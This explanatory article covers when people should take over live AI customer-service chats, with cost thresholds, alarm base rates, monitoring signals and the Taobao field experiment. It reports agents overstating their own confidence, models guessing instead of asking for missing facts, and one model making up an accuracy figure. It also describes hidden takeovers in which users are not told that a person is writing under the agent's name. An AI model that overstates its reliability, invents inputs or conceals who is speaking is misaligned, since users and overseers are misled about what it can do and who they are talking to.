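# When a person takes over a live AI conversation, and what it does to user trust

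## What it means for a person to take over an AI conversation

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that converses with people and can also act for them, such as by issuing a refund, changing a booking or setting up a payment. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and is accountable for it. Many operators also employ supervisors, who watch the agent's conversations and may step into one. A takeover happens when a person replaces the agent in answering the user or acting for them during a live conversation. The person receives the conversation with its history and unfinished actions (the handover), and the agent may later resume it (the return).

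*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a small takeover from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. An AI agent spent three rounds on a customer's complaint that a refund was too low before a human worker took over, found that the claim had left out a service fee, and refunded it.

In a harder case, a bank's AI agent is helping a customer send £2,400 to someone they have never paid before. Only the final confirmation remains when the customer types that the man on the phone is telling them to hurry. He could be a fraudster, or he could be a builder who wants his deposit before he orders the timber.

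### What does not count as a takeover

A person takes over an AI conversation when they, rather than the AI, produce the next reply or make the next move. Four common practices involve a person but don't meet this definition.

If the bank requires an employee to sign off every transfer to a new payee, that is approval. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich, 2025) sorts service software into six arrangements of person and machine. In one, called human-in-command, the AI drafts a reply and nothing reaches the customer until a person agrees. ASAPP's *Human-in-the-Loop Agent (HILA)* calls the same arrangement "Approver mode". The approver accepts or rejects the agent's proposal at a point the operator set in advance, and the agent keeps running the conversation. An employee who rejects the proposal and writes a different reply has taken over.

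A person who reads the transcript afterwards can no longer change the conversation. In the software described in UltraCart's *AI supervisor*, a guide to overseeing AI phone agents, the transcript stays on the screen when a call ends, but the controls for intervening disappear.

The agent could also post the number of the bank's fraud line. This is a referral, and the customer must make the call themselves, perhaps with the man still talking on the other line. In a warm transfer, the operator connects the user directly to the next helper, who already knows the situation. If that helper then answers in the agent's place, the transfer has led to a takeover.

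Or the bank might message someone else, such as a relative the customer has named as a trusted contact. That person now knows about the situation, but the agent is still talking to the customer.

### What starts one

A trigger is whatever starts the takeover. The simplest trigger is a request from the user, such as "can I speak to someone?" In Google Cloud's *User guide* for supervisor software, the operator writes this trigger into the AI agent's instructions, so that a request for a live agent ends the automated session and marks it for escalation.

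The agent itself requests a person when it reaches a limit that the operator has set. Wulf and colleagues describe ServiceNow's virtual agent, which scores how confident it is that it has understood each message. Below a threshold, typically about 60 percent, it falls back on a scripted routine or sends the conversation to a person. For example, a technician who types an error code gets an automated answer, while one who reports a loud grinding noise probably gets a human expert. An operator may also reserve some decisions for people, and ASAPP's *Preparing your contact center for the human in the loop* lists discounts, account closures and payment extensions as examples. The agent's request starts a takeover if the person goes on to deal with the customer, but if the person only grants or refuses what the agent asked for, it is approval.

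An automatic alarm comes from separate monitoring that runs while the agent continues the conversation. UltraCart's software puts a red badge reading INTERVENE on calls with long silences, signs of distress or an agent stuck in a loop. UltraCart advises supervisors to treat its badges as hints. The bank might have a rule that triggers an alarm when a customer mentions being in a hurry while paying a new payee. An alarm over the builder's deposit would be a false alarm if the conversation didn't need a person.

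A supervisor can decide to take over without a signal from the software. In the Salesforce product that Wulf and colleagues examined, supervisors read live transcripts and transfer a chat when they see fit. A supervisor at the bank might notice, before any rule is triggered, that the customer has stopped answering the agent's questions and only wants to know how long the payment will take.

A takeover often has more than one trigger. Google Cloud's software flags a conversation and shows it to a supervisor, who decides what to do, whereas on Taobao the alarm itself moved the chat to a worker. An operator that logs both only as "alarm" will not know later whether a person made the decision.

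### How far the person goes

In the fullest form of takeover, the person answers openly. In UltraCart's version, the AI agent tells the caller "I'm going to hand you to a person now" and leaves the line, and the supervisor continues the call. The supervisor can also cut the agent off without an announcement, which UltraCart recommends only for situations such as an aggressive caller.

A person can instead edit or write the replies that go out under the agent's name. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot?*, studied a telecommunications company that worked this way. Its website chatbot, Lisa, introduced itself as automated and answered alone when its software identified what the customer wanted with a confidence score above 0.95. All other messages went to an employee, who could confirm the software's suggested reply, change it or write a new one, and the customer received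 the result in the same chat window. Employees took over when they changed or wrote a reply, but not when they only approved one. Before the experiment, the chatbot gave customers no sign that employees were involved.

In the lightest degree of takeover, a supervisor privately instructs the AI agent during the conversation. UltraCart calls this a whisper. The supervisor types a message that the customer never hears, and the software adds it to the text from which the model produces its next reply. UltraCart gives "Confirm the order number before continuing" as an example of a good whisper. Dialpad's *Working as a Digital Contact Center Supervisor* (2026) describes the same tool for supervising human staff in contact centres.

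A whisper is a borderline case of takeover because the agent still answers the user. It counts as takeover when the supervisor makes the decision. If a supervisor at the bank whispers "do not confirm this payment, ask who is calling", the supervisor has made the decision and the agent supplies the wording. A whisper to sound a little warmer is closer to coaching. UltraCart promises only that the agent *may* work a whisper into what it says next, so a supervisor can't rely on one to stop the £2,400 payment.

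A takeover is hidden when nobody tells the user that a person has stepped in. This can easily happen when the person writes under the AI agent's name, but it can also happen when the person replaces the agent completely. Insighto, a vendor of chat agents, describes its handoff as silent unless the operator scripts a message. Cresta, whose product offers all three degrees of takeover, has presented invisibility as a strength, advertising "intervention that feels seamless to the customer" (Cresta, 2025). Vendors' pages are good evidence of what the products can do, but they provide no evidence of how users react.

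### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

Trust is the user's willingness to depend on the agent or the operator, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the user's behaviour, such as whether they follow the advice, check it, return another day or ask for a person. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with intentions and circumstances affecting whether one leads to the other. For example, a customer who trusts a bank's agent may have no time to use it, while one who distrusts it may use it anyway because the branch has closed.

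People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefit. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means relying on the agent where it is right and not where it is wrong. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, gives two rates for measuring it: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

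Two rates can show how trust rises while reliance gets worse. In an example with invented figures, customers ask the bank's agent 100 questions, and it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Supervisors then begin to step in openly, customers like it, and the bank measures again on another 100 questions with the same split.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust score (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Correct answers followed, of 80 | 72 | 76 |
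| Wrong answers caught, of 20 | 14 | 4 |
| Answers followed in all | 78 | 92 |
| Right decisions in all | 86 | 80 |

Trust and use of the agent's advice have both risen, but customers now act on 16 wrong answers where they used to act on 6, perhaps because they assume that somebody is watching and have stopped checking for themselves. A bank that looked only at trust and use would miss this and call its takeovers a success.

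It would take experiments on takeovers to show whether they have this effect. Experiments on chatbots alone show that people's feelings about an AI don't always match the quality of its advice. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and let them look elsewhere for the answers. People with a warm-sounding chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than people with a neutral one. Yazan and colleagues also cite research closer to the bank example, in which Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) found that users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was worse.

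Lowering trust is not enough by itself. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health questions, risk warnings reduced trust in language models but barely changed people's confidence in deciding when to use them (3.85 out of 5 with a warning, 3.97 without). Operators also cannot count on new users to be wary. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) relied heavily on the AI from the first trial, and those who were unsure of their own answer were still persuaded by an unhelpful model 61 percent of the time.

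So a trust score is a poor measure of calibrated reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reach the same conclusion in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* after reviewing 22 studies. Counting how often a user follows the AI is a cruder measure, and it has problems too. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers have used this count to measure both well-placed trust and appropriate reliance. At the imaginary bank, the count rose from 78 to 92. Chat logs record what users say next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, omit most of what users believe and later decide. The bank can read "ok, thanks" in a log without learning that the customer made the payment by another route ten minutes later.

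A takeover also complicates trust because the user now has two parties to trust. A customer may think better of the bank because it sent a person, but worse of the AI agent because it needed help. A single question about "trust in the service" would not separate these two opinions.

### The bank's choices

The customer is still waiting, with a man on the phone, while the bank decides whether one remark about hurrying is enough reason to bring in a person. A takeover takes up some of a supervisor's time and mildly annoys the customer if the man is the builder, but leaving the agent alone may cost the customer £2,400 if he is a fraudster.

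The supervisor also has to decide when to step in. They could do it immediately, or first let the agent ask who is calling and whether the customer has met the caller. The answers would help to tell whether the caller is a fraudster or a real builder, but the customer could confirm the payment while the agent is asking.

The supervisor must also decide whether to announce that a person from the bank has joined and explain why, or to write under the agent's name. One problem with an announcement is that a stranger who suddenly appears and claims to be from the bank looks much like the fraud itself. The man on the phone may also be hearing every message read aloud.

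Someone has to be responsible for the unfinished payment as soon as the supervisor takes over. The bank can hold it, cancel it or leave it open, but if nobody decides, the agent may complete it while the supervisor is still typing. The last choice is when to give the conversation back to the agent. If the agent has no record of what the supervisor said, it could find the unfinished payment and offer to complete it.

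Few experiments test these choices directly. Wang and colleagues describe the evidence on human intervention in AI customer service as limited, and say most earlier work concerns autopilots, robotics and medical AI, where a person corrects a well-defined error. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from neighbouring fields, and we can only infer how well it applies here. Crisis lines, the phone and chat services for people in distress, face a problem much like the bank's when they pass a frightened person from one helper to another. But if both helpers are people, the transfer cannot show how a user reacts when a person replaces a machine. Driving research does cover people taking over from machines, and researchers can easily count disengagements, the moments in a self-driving test when the automated system stops driving and a person takes control. However, a driver may have only seconds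 to respond, while a supervisor in a chat may have minutes. A driver who takes the wheel also knows who is steering, whereas a chat user knows who is speaking only if someone says so. Gnewuch and colleagues showed 120 people videos of a customer's chat in which an employee stepped in, and asked how far they believed a human had been involved. On a seven-point scale, those who saw no notice averaged 1.46, while those who saw a message announcing a human colleague at that moment averaged 6.17.

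## Deciding when to step in: risk, cost and false alarms

To decide whether the customer sending £2,400 needs a supervisor, the bank can compare the cost of a takeover with the harm it would probably prevent. The comparison uses four quantities:

- p, the chance that the conversation ends badly if the agent carries on alone
- H, the harm if it does
- e, the share of that harm that a takeover would prevent
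- C, the cost of a takeover, counting both staff time and the disturbance to the user

### The threshold

If the agent carries on alone, the expected harm is p × H. A takeover prevents a share e of that harm, or p × e × H on average, and costs C. The supervisor should step in when p × e × H is greater than C, which happens when the risk p is above the threshold p* = C/(eH).

If H is 100, C is 2 and a takeover would prevent half the harm (e = 0.5), the threshold is 2/(0.5 × 100), or 4 percent. At that risk, stepping in breaks even, although 24 out of 25 conversations would have ended well without a person. If a delay cuts e to 0.2, the threshold rises to 10 percent, and a conversation with a 6 percent risk is no longer worth taking over.

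In an invented but plausible example, a takeover costs the bank £6 and saves, on average, 80 percent of the £2,400 at stake if it happens before the customer confirms the payment. The threshold for stepping in is then 6/(0.8 × 2,400), or about a 0.3 percent (1 in 320) chance of fraud. If the money has already gone and the bank recovers only 5 percent of such losses, the threshold rises to 5 percent. When a customer mentions being hurried by a man on the phone, the risk surely exceeds the first threshold, but it is less clear whether it exceeds the second.

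Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *Fire Now, Fire Later*, worked out nearly the same rule for alarms in business processes such as loan applications. They add a cost, F, that arises only when the intervention was unnecessary, and the threshold becomes (C + F)/(eH + F). In the example with a 4 percent threshold, an F of 3 raises it to 9.4 percent, so a fairly small penalty for stepping in unnecessarily more than doubles the risk needed to justify a takeover.

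F also affects which intervention to choose. In one example from Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues, a bank suspects that someone has stolen a customer's card details. Blocking the card automatically costs little, but the customer may leave if the bank blocks it by mistake. A phone call takes more staff time but does less damage if the suspicion is wrong. They recommend calling when fraud is possible and blocking when it is nearly certain. The bank with the £2,400 payment has a similar range of options, from having the agent ask a question to having a supervisor cancel the transfer.

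### Waiting for another message

Waiting usually makes p more certain and e smaller. To compare these effects, we can extend the example, keeping H at 100 and C at 2. A takeover now would prevent half the harm. A takeover one message later would prevent only a fifth, but that message would reveal for certain whether the conversation was going wrong. Stepping in now gains 50p − 2 on average. Waiting, and then stepping in only if necessary, gains p × (20 − 2), or 18p. The two are equal when p is 6.25 percent. Above that, the supervisor should act at once. Between 4 and 6.25 percent, stepping in now is better than never stepping in, but waiting is better still. Real messages seldom show for certain whether a conversation is going wrong, so in practice the cut-off lies somewhere between 4 and 6.25 percent.

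*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats a similar choice as an optimal-stopping problem, which means deciding when to stop gathering evidence and act. An AI model works through a task and can pass it to a stronger model at any step. Under simplifying assumptions about the evidence, Shaikh proves that the best policy is to pass the task on when the model's estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, and that this threshold changes as the work goes on. The next piece of evidence leaves the estimate unchanged on average, but it is still useful because it may move the estimate far enough to change the decision.

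Shaikh assumes that the stronger model does equally well whenever it takes over, but a supervisor who arrives after the payment does much worse. The proof therefore supports a threshold that changes during the conversation but omits the main drawback of waiting. Field experiments such as the one on Taobao are needed to measure how fast e falls in real chats.

Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tested delayed alarms on records of past cases, including loan applications at a Dutch bank and traffic fines in Italy. Their software could raise an alarm as soon as the estimated risk crossed the threshold, or wait until the risk had stayed above it for up to seven events in a row. In most settings the software did best with no delay, but waiting sometimes cut the average cost per case by 20 percent or more because it filtered out brief jumps in the estimate. Nobody intervened in these cases, and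 the researchers assumed values for e, so the results concern the timing of alarms, not the effect of a person's help.

Evidence that a conversation is failing tends to come late. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three language models read failed interactions from five datasets and rate how much each turn had to do with the failure. In customer support, only 4.7 percent of turns received a high rating, and the first of these came on average 73 percent of the way through, or around message 15 in a chat of 20. In the other four datasets, the average ranged from 59 to 84 percent. Human ratings of 50 interactions showed the same pattern. If an alarm goes off only once the evidence is clear, the supervisor will often have only the last few messages in which to step in.

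The bank can partly avoid the trade-off by holding the payment while the agent asks who is calling. The hold keeps e from falling, so the bank gains the information from another message and can still save the money. A hold is harder to justify when the customer's house purchase completes in ten minutes.

### Why most alarms are false

If few conversations need a person, even a good alarm will be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose an operator handles 100,000 conversations and 500 of them (0.5 percent) need a takeover. An alarm that catches 90 percent of those and also fires in 5 percent of the rest will flag 450 conversations correctly and 4,975 wrongly.

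| | 5% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that need a person | 500 | 500 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 450 |
| False alarms | 4,975 | 995 |
| All alarms | 5,425 | 1,445 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 8.3% | 31% |
| Staff hours at six minutes per alarm | 543 | 145 |

False alarms far outnumber the 450 correct ones because the 5 percent false-alarm rate applies to 99,500 conversations. Reducing that rate to 1 percent saves about 400 hours of work. The table assumes that the better alarm still catches 450 cases, but an operator who only makes the same alarm less sensitive will miss more of them.

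An alarm that is right 8.3 percent of the time can still be worth answering. Taking over after every alarm does more good than harm if the threshold, C/(eH), is 4 percent, but not if supervisors arrive late and the threshold is 10 percent. The operator therefore has to compare the share of correct alarms with the threshold to judge whether an alarm is good enough.

It also needs enough staff. A team with 200 hours available can answer 2,000 of the 5,425 alarms. If it takes them in no particular order, it will reach about 166 of the 500 people who need help. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues assume that every alarm leads to an intervention however busy the staff are, which they name as a limit of their model. When a team is busy, taking over one conversation can keep a supervisor from joining a more urgent one.

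Supervisors can save much of their time by reading each conversation before stepping in. If a supervisor needs one minute to read each conversation and always recognises the real cases, the 5,425 alarms take about 90 hours to read and the 450 takeovers another 45. The total is 135 hours instead of 543, and no supervisor takes over a conversation unnecessarily. Real supervisors will make mistakes, particularly if they have come to expect false alarms because eleven out of twelve are false.

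The base rate also matters when an operator reads a vendor's or researcher's test results, because precision depends on the share of cases that need a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports a triage agent whose handoffs had precision and recall above 90 percent. Precision is the share of the agent's handoffs that were necessary, and recall is the share of necessary handoffs that it made. An agent that scores 90 percent on both measures, in a test where half the cases need a person, has a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, only 4.3 percent of its handoffs among the 100,000 conversations above would be necessary.

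### What the signals miss

An operator can't observe the risk, p, directly and has to infer it from signals in the conversation. Some common signals are evidence about H, e or C rather than p.

| Signal | What it helps to estimate | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | p | Is often high on tasks that fail |
| A change of topic | p | Fires on harmless new questions |
| Sentiment | p | Misses users who are polite or hide their distress |
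| Repeated failure | p | Comes late, after several bad answers |
| An explicit request | C, and sometimes p | Misses users who cannot or do not ask |
| An irreversible action | H and e | Fires on every ordinary payment |

**The model's confidence** is the easiest signal to get, because the operator only has to ask for it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models and had each model estimate whether the work would succeed. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22 percent of the tasks but predicted a success rate of 77 percent after reviewing its finished work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same overconfidence in GPT-5.1, whose stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks.

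If a model is merely too optimistic, the operator can correct its confidence scores. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) does this with 100 checked examples, then sends a question from a small model to a larger one, and finally to a human expert if the larger model is still uncertain. But this correction can't help if failures and successes receive the same scores. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex gave a successful piece of work a higher score than a failed one only 58 percent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. When they asked for estimates during the work, Claude Opus 4.5's confidence estimates fell in 97 percent of its runs, whether or not the run was heading for failure. An operator who stepped in whenever confidence fell would have interrupted nearly every run. These were programming tasks and operators now have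 newer models, so the figures don't show how a bank's agent would do, but they are a reason to test an agent's confidence scores before relying on them.

**A change of topic** may mean that the user has moved beyond what the agent can handle, or only that they have a second question. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that counts clarifications and requests for a person, and resets the counts when the topic changes so that an old problem doesn't affect a new one. If a customer fails to get a refund, asks about a delivery and then returns to the refund, the counts could therefore start again from zero and hide the unresolved problem. This is an inference from the design, and a test on real conversations would be needed to show how often it happens.

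**Sentiment** is how positive or negative the user's messages sound. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (2024) used conversations from a working customer system to test established methods for detecting sentiment, emotion and dialogue breakdowns. Most were inadequate for finding frustrated users. A keyword-based rule was usually right when it flagged frustration but missed many cases. Language models can also miss dissatisfaction in a polite message. In the Taobao data, Wang and colleagues found that the model labelled "Hello, why can I not use the red envelopes?" (a kind of voucher) as neutral because of the greeting, while a human reader saw some dissatisfaction. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, people and software agreed only about 60 percent of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration. Sentiment detection might also miss the bank's customer, who might well be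 calm after being persuaded that the payment will protect their savings.

**Repeated failure** is a more direct sign of trouble, but recognising it is harder than counting messages. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses 371 support dialogues to test a written rule that the agent should escalate when the user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, in any wording. A message that adds new information doesn't count. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, judged correctly whether the agent had followed the rule in 56 percent of cases. When software split the rule into simpler questions and combined the answers, the same model reached 82 percent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 91 percent using programs made in this way. Even a perfect detector would act late under this rule, because the user must raise the request three times before the agent has to escalate.

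*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) reports that a second program, watching for repeated actions and long delays, raised an agent's success rate from 76 to 84 percent. The experiment is very weak evidence for using those signals to trigger a handover. The program handed over to a person in only 3 of 517 runs, and only one of those succeeded, so handovers can't explain the increase. The average run also lasted about a tenth of a millisecond, far too short for a language model to have replied.

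**An explicit request** leaves little doubt about what the user wants. It also lowers C, since a person who has asked for help won't mind the interruption. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, a fixed set of rules first decides whether to escalate the request to a person. This protects staff time but risks refusing someone who has good reasons they haven't explained. The bank's customer, by contrast, may not ask for anyone, because a fraudster would tell them not to.

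**An irreversible action** is different because it is only weak evidence that anything is wrong. Most payments to new payees are legitimate. But the harm can be large, and a supervisor can do much more before the action than after it, so the threshold is low just before the customer confirms and rises sharply immediately afterwards. This signal is most useful when the bank combines it with evidence about p. The remark about hurrying might not justify a takeover when the customer is asking about opening hours, but it does when the customer is one click away from sending £2,400.

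### Leaving the decision to software

An operator can train a separate monitor to combine these signals. Baidya and colleagues trained theirs only on whether past interactions had succeeded or failed, so nobody had to label individual messages. At its best setting, it judged 87 percent of customer-support conversations and 81 percent of appointment-booking conversations correctly. Checking 100,000 support conversations of 20 messages each would cost about $15 at their reported rate, compared with about $40,000 using GPT-5.2.

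Their measure of success treats a missed failure and a false alarm as equally bad, but in the example with a 4 percent threshold, a miss forgoes a net benefit of 48 and a false alarm wastes 2. A monitor tuned to maximize accuracy will tend not to send an alert until failure is more likely than not, which is far too late for this operator. The operator would do better to apply its own 4 percent threshold to the monitor's estimate of p. Baidya and colleagues didn't test whether intervening after an alert improved the outcome.

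The agent can also make the decision itself. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, offensive comments and films. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass it to a person. The researchers told the models how accurate a prediction of that kind usually was, and calculated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This threshold was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini, so it acted on predictions that were little better than a coin toss. The threshold was 91 percent for GPT-5-nano, from the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100 percent, which means that the model would have escalated more than half of its decisions even if they were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its behaviour.

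When the researchers withheld the accuracy figures, the models' escalation rates implied overconfidence in 66 percent of the combinations of model and situation. On average, GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy was 80 percent, close to the true 78, but it was 38 points too low in one situation and 27 points too high in another.

Telling a model the cost of each mistake helped most when it was also allowed to reason. With both, GPT-5-mini chose the option with the lower expected cost 87 percent of the time, up from 65 percent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work out the expected costs step by step, and it chose almost perfectly, even on a kind of decision they had left out of its training. When the prompt didn't include the accuracy figure, the model made one up and calculated correctly from it, so its share of correct choices fell to about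 84 percent. Training can therefore teach an agent the threshold rule, but the agent still needs a reliable estimate of p.

Agents also have to notice when they lack necessary information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with several necessary facts removed or obscured. The agents could ask a simulated human questions, but it answered only those about the missing or obscured facts.

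| Model | Gaps resolved, database tasks | Relevant questions, database tasks | Gaps resolved, programming tasks | Relevant questions, programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

The models solved 86 to 91 percent of the database tasks within three attempts when they were given all the facts, but between 5 and 39 percent when they had to ask for missing ones. The GPT models mostly guessed instead of asking, while Gemini asked many questions that didn't help. Trinh and colleagues improved a smaller model by rewarding it for good questions, and the improvement carried over from one type of task to the other, so the weakness is at least partly due to training.

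Each of these experiments either ended at the decision to escalate or used another program in place of the person. They provide evidence about when agents ask for help, which is a related question, but they don't show how users fare after a real takeover.

### Putting a price on harm

An operator may object that it can't put a number on H. The bank can count the £2,400, but it has no obvious way to add the shame of being deceived or the fear of answering the phone again. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of when people ask a clarifying question instead of acting on a guess, similarly notes that there is no obvious common unit for the downsides of each choice, which include delay and the embarrassment of seeming incompetent.

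Any fixed threshold already implies a value for the harm, even if no one has written it down. Rearranging the rule gives H = C/(e × p*). An operator that steps in at a 4 percent risk, when a takeover costs 2 and prevents half the harm, is acting as if the harm were worth 100.

The same calculation works for real products, if their confidence scores are accurate and a person always corrects the error. ServiceNow's cut-off of about 60 percent implies that a misunderstanding is 2.5 times as bad as bringing in a person, and the chatbot Lisa's cut-off of 95 percent implies a ratio of 20. For the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested, the ratio was about 2 for GPT-5-mini and 11 for GPT-5-nano. An operator that switched from one to the other would change the weight it gives its customers' problems by a factor of about five, probably without noticing.

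Any threshold for stepping in implies a trade-off between harm to users and staff time, but that trade-off isn't necessarily fair, and often nobody chose it. A manager with four supervisors may set the threshold to produce enough alerts for four people, and one whose targets reward a low escalation rate will set it higher still. When a user may be suicidal, the potential harm is so great that almost any risk would justify a person's attention, but who gets it ends up depending on the number of staff.

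The decision also depends on whose costs the operator counts. In another example from Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues, a Dutch agency investigates people who may be receiving too much unemployment benefit. The researchers counted only staff time as the cost of a needless investigation, because the agency is a monopoly and can't lose customers to a competitor. The person under investigation would probably count other costs. The bank could make the opposite mistake by ignoring what a missed fraud costs the customer. If it doesn't have to refund the £2,400 and counts only the £5 of paperwork for a fraud report, a £6 takeover is never worthwhile, however certain the bank is that the man on the phone is a thief.

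## Early and late takeovers in a large customer service experiment

The main evidence on how much harm a late takeover does comes from an August 2024 experiment on Taobao, in which people took over real conversations from an AI agent. Wang and colleagues found that takeovers went badly when they followed an alarm for customer frustration, and better when supervisors stepped in on their own judgement. They attribute the difference mainly to timing. They may be right, but the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from differences between the chats that the alarm and the supervisors selected.

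### How the experiment worked

Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them supervised an AI agent, while the 345 in the control group answered every customer themselves. Neither group used the agent in the first two weeks of August, so the researchers could compare how each worker's results changed after it was introduced. Their data cover 680,676 chats.

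The workers were remote freelancers who typically had about three chats open at once. Only 5.8 percent of chats involved the standardised problems that Alibaba let the agent handle. Each of the agent's chats had a supervisor, who answered other customers at the same time.

Supervisors could follow the agent's chats on a separate screen and step in when they saw fit. Because they couldn't watch everything, Alibaba added two alarms that passed a chat to the supervisor. One went off at signs of frustration, or of doubt about who was answering and whether they were competent. The other went off when the customer's request changed to something beyond the agent's abilities. Once supervisors took over, whether by choice or after an alarm, they finished the chat themselves.

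Random assignment supports firm conclusions about the combined effect of the agent and supervisor. Chats that suited the agent became about 15 percent shorter, and their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who returned with the same problem within seven days showed no clear change in the main analysis, which used daily averages, but rose by 2.5 percentage points in a check that used hourly averages.

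Ratings rose slightly, by 0.09, in the chats the same workers handled entirely by themselves. The workers also switched away from these chats less often, perhaps because the agent had taken on some of their work. Across all chats, this gain roughly offset the lower satisfaction of customers who got the agent, and the average rating didn't change significantly.

### What happened in each kind of chat

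Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by what had triggered a takeover, if there was one. They paired each chat with one that a control worker had handled from start to finish. The paired chats had similar opening messages and problems, and the customers and workers had similar histories. The table shows changes relative to these control chats.

| Trigger | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
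|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alarm | 4,879 (44.1%) | 21% longer | No clear change (+0.4 points) | No clear change (−0.007) |
| Emotional alarm | 954 (8.6%) | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Supervisor's judgement | 1,362 (12.3%) | 10% longer | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.524 |
| No takeover | 3,874 (35.0%) | 48% shorter | No clear change (−0.6 points) | −0.858 |

The changes in duration given here differ from the percentages that Wang and colleagues report, which are their coefficients multiplied by 100. They analysed the natural logarithm of duration, so a coefficient of b multiplies duration by e^b. Multiplying b by 100 gives roughly the right percentage only when b is near zero. For emotional alarms, b is 0.408 and e^0.408 is about 1.50, so the chats were about 50 percent longer, rather than the published 40.8 percent. For chats without a takeover, b is −0.646 and e^−0.646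 is about 0.52, so the chats were about 48 percent shorter, rather than the published 64.6 percent.

Takeovers after a technical alarm worked well. They took about a fifth more time than having a person handle the whole conversation, but customers were about as satisfied and no more likely to come back. Within the margin of error, the rating could have changed by nearly 0.2 in either direction, so a small drop is still possible.

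Takeovers after an emotional alarm had the worst results on all three measures. The chats took 50% longer, ratings fell by almost one point, and more customers had to come back. Supervisors who took over on their own judgement did better on each measure, although their customers still gave lower ratings than customers in the control group.

### Why late takeovers might go badly

Wang and colleagues propose that an emotional alarm brings in the worker too late, when the customer is already upset, and that the worker then puts in less effort because the chat looks hard to save. They connect this to learned helplessness, the theory that people stop trying once they learn that their actions make no difference. Lu, one of the researchers, gives the same explanation in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, adding that workers know from experience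 how hard it is to turn an angry customer around.

To measure effort, the researchers counted what workers wrote after taking over and had a language model score it on four qualities. The model's scores agreed with human ratings of 500 sampled chats more than 90 percent of the time on each quality.

| After the takeover | Emotional alarm | Technical alarm | Supervisor's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
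| Messages from the worker | 8.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Proactivity (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Seeking information (1 to 3) | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| Offering solutions (1 to 3) | 1.71 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Worker's share of all rounds | 43% | 65% | 60% |

After an emotional alarm, workers sent about one fewer message and were less likely to take the initiative, for example by explaining the next step before the customer asked. They were no less empathetic, so they seem to have stayed polite while doing less to solve the problem.

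The last row mostly reflects when the worker arrived, so it is weaker evidence of low effort than it looks. A round is one exchange between the customer and whoever is answering. Workers contributed 5.1 rounds after an emotional alarm, 5.5 after a technical one and 5.4 after stepping in themselves, and these differences are within the margin of error. Using these figures and the workers' shares, we can roughly estimate that the agent had been talking for about seven rounds before takeovers that followed emotional alarms, and between three and four before the others. This is good evidence that emotional alarms came later.

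The other differences in effort could have causes besides helplessness. By the seventh round, the agent has probably asked for the order number and the screenshot, so the worker has less to ask for. The agent may also have tried the easy solutions. The researchers told the scoring model to give low marks when a chat contained little evidence, which may have lowered the scores of workers who wrote less.

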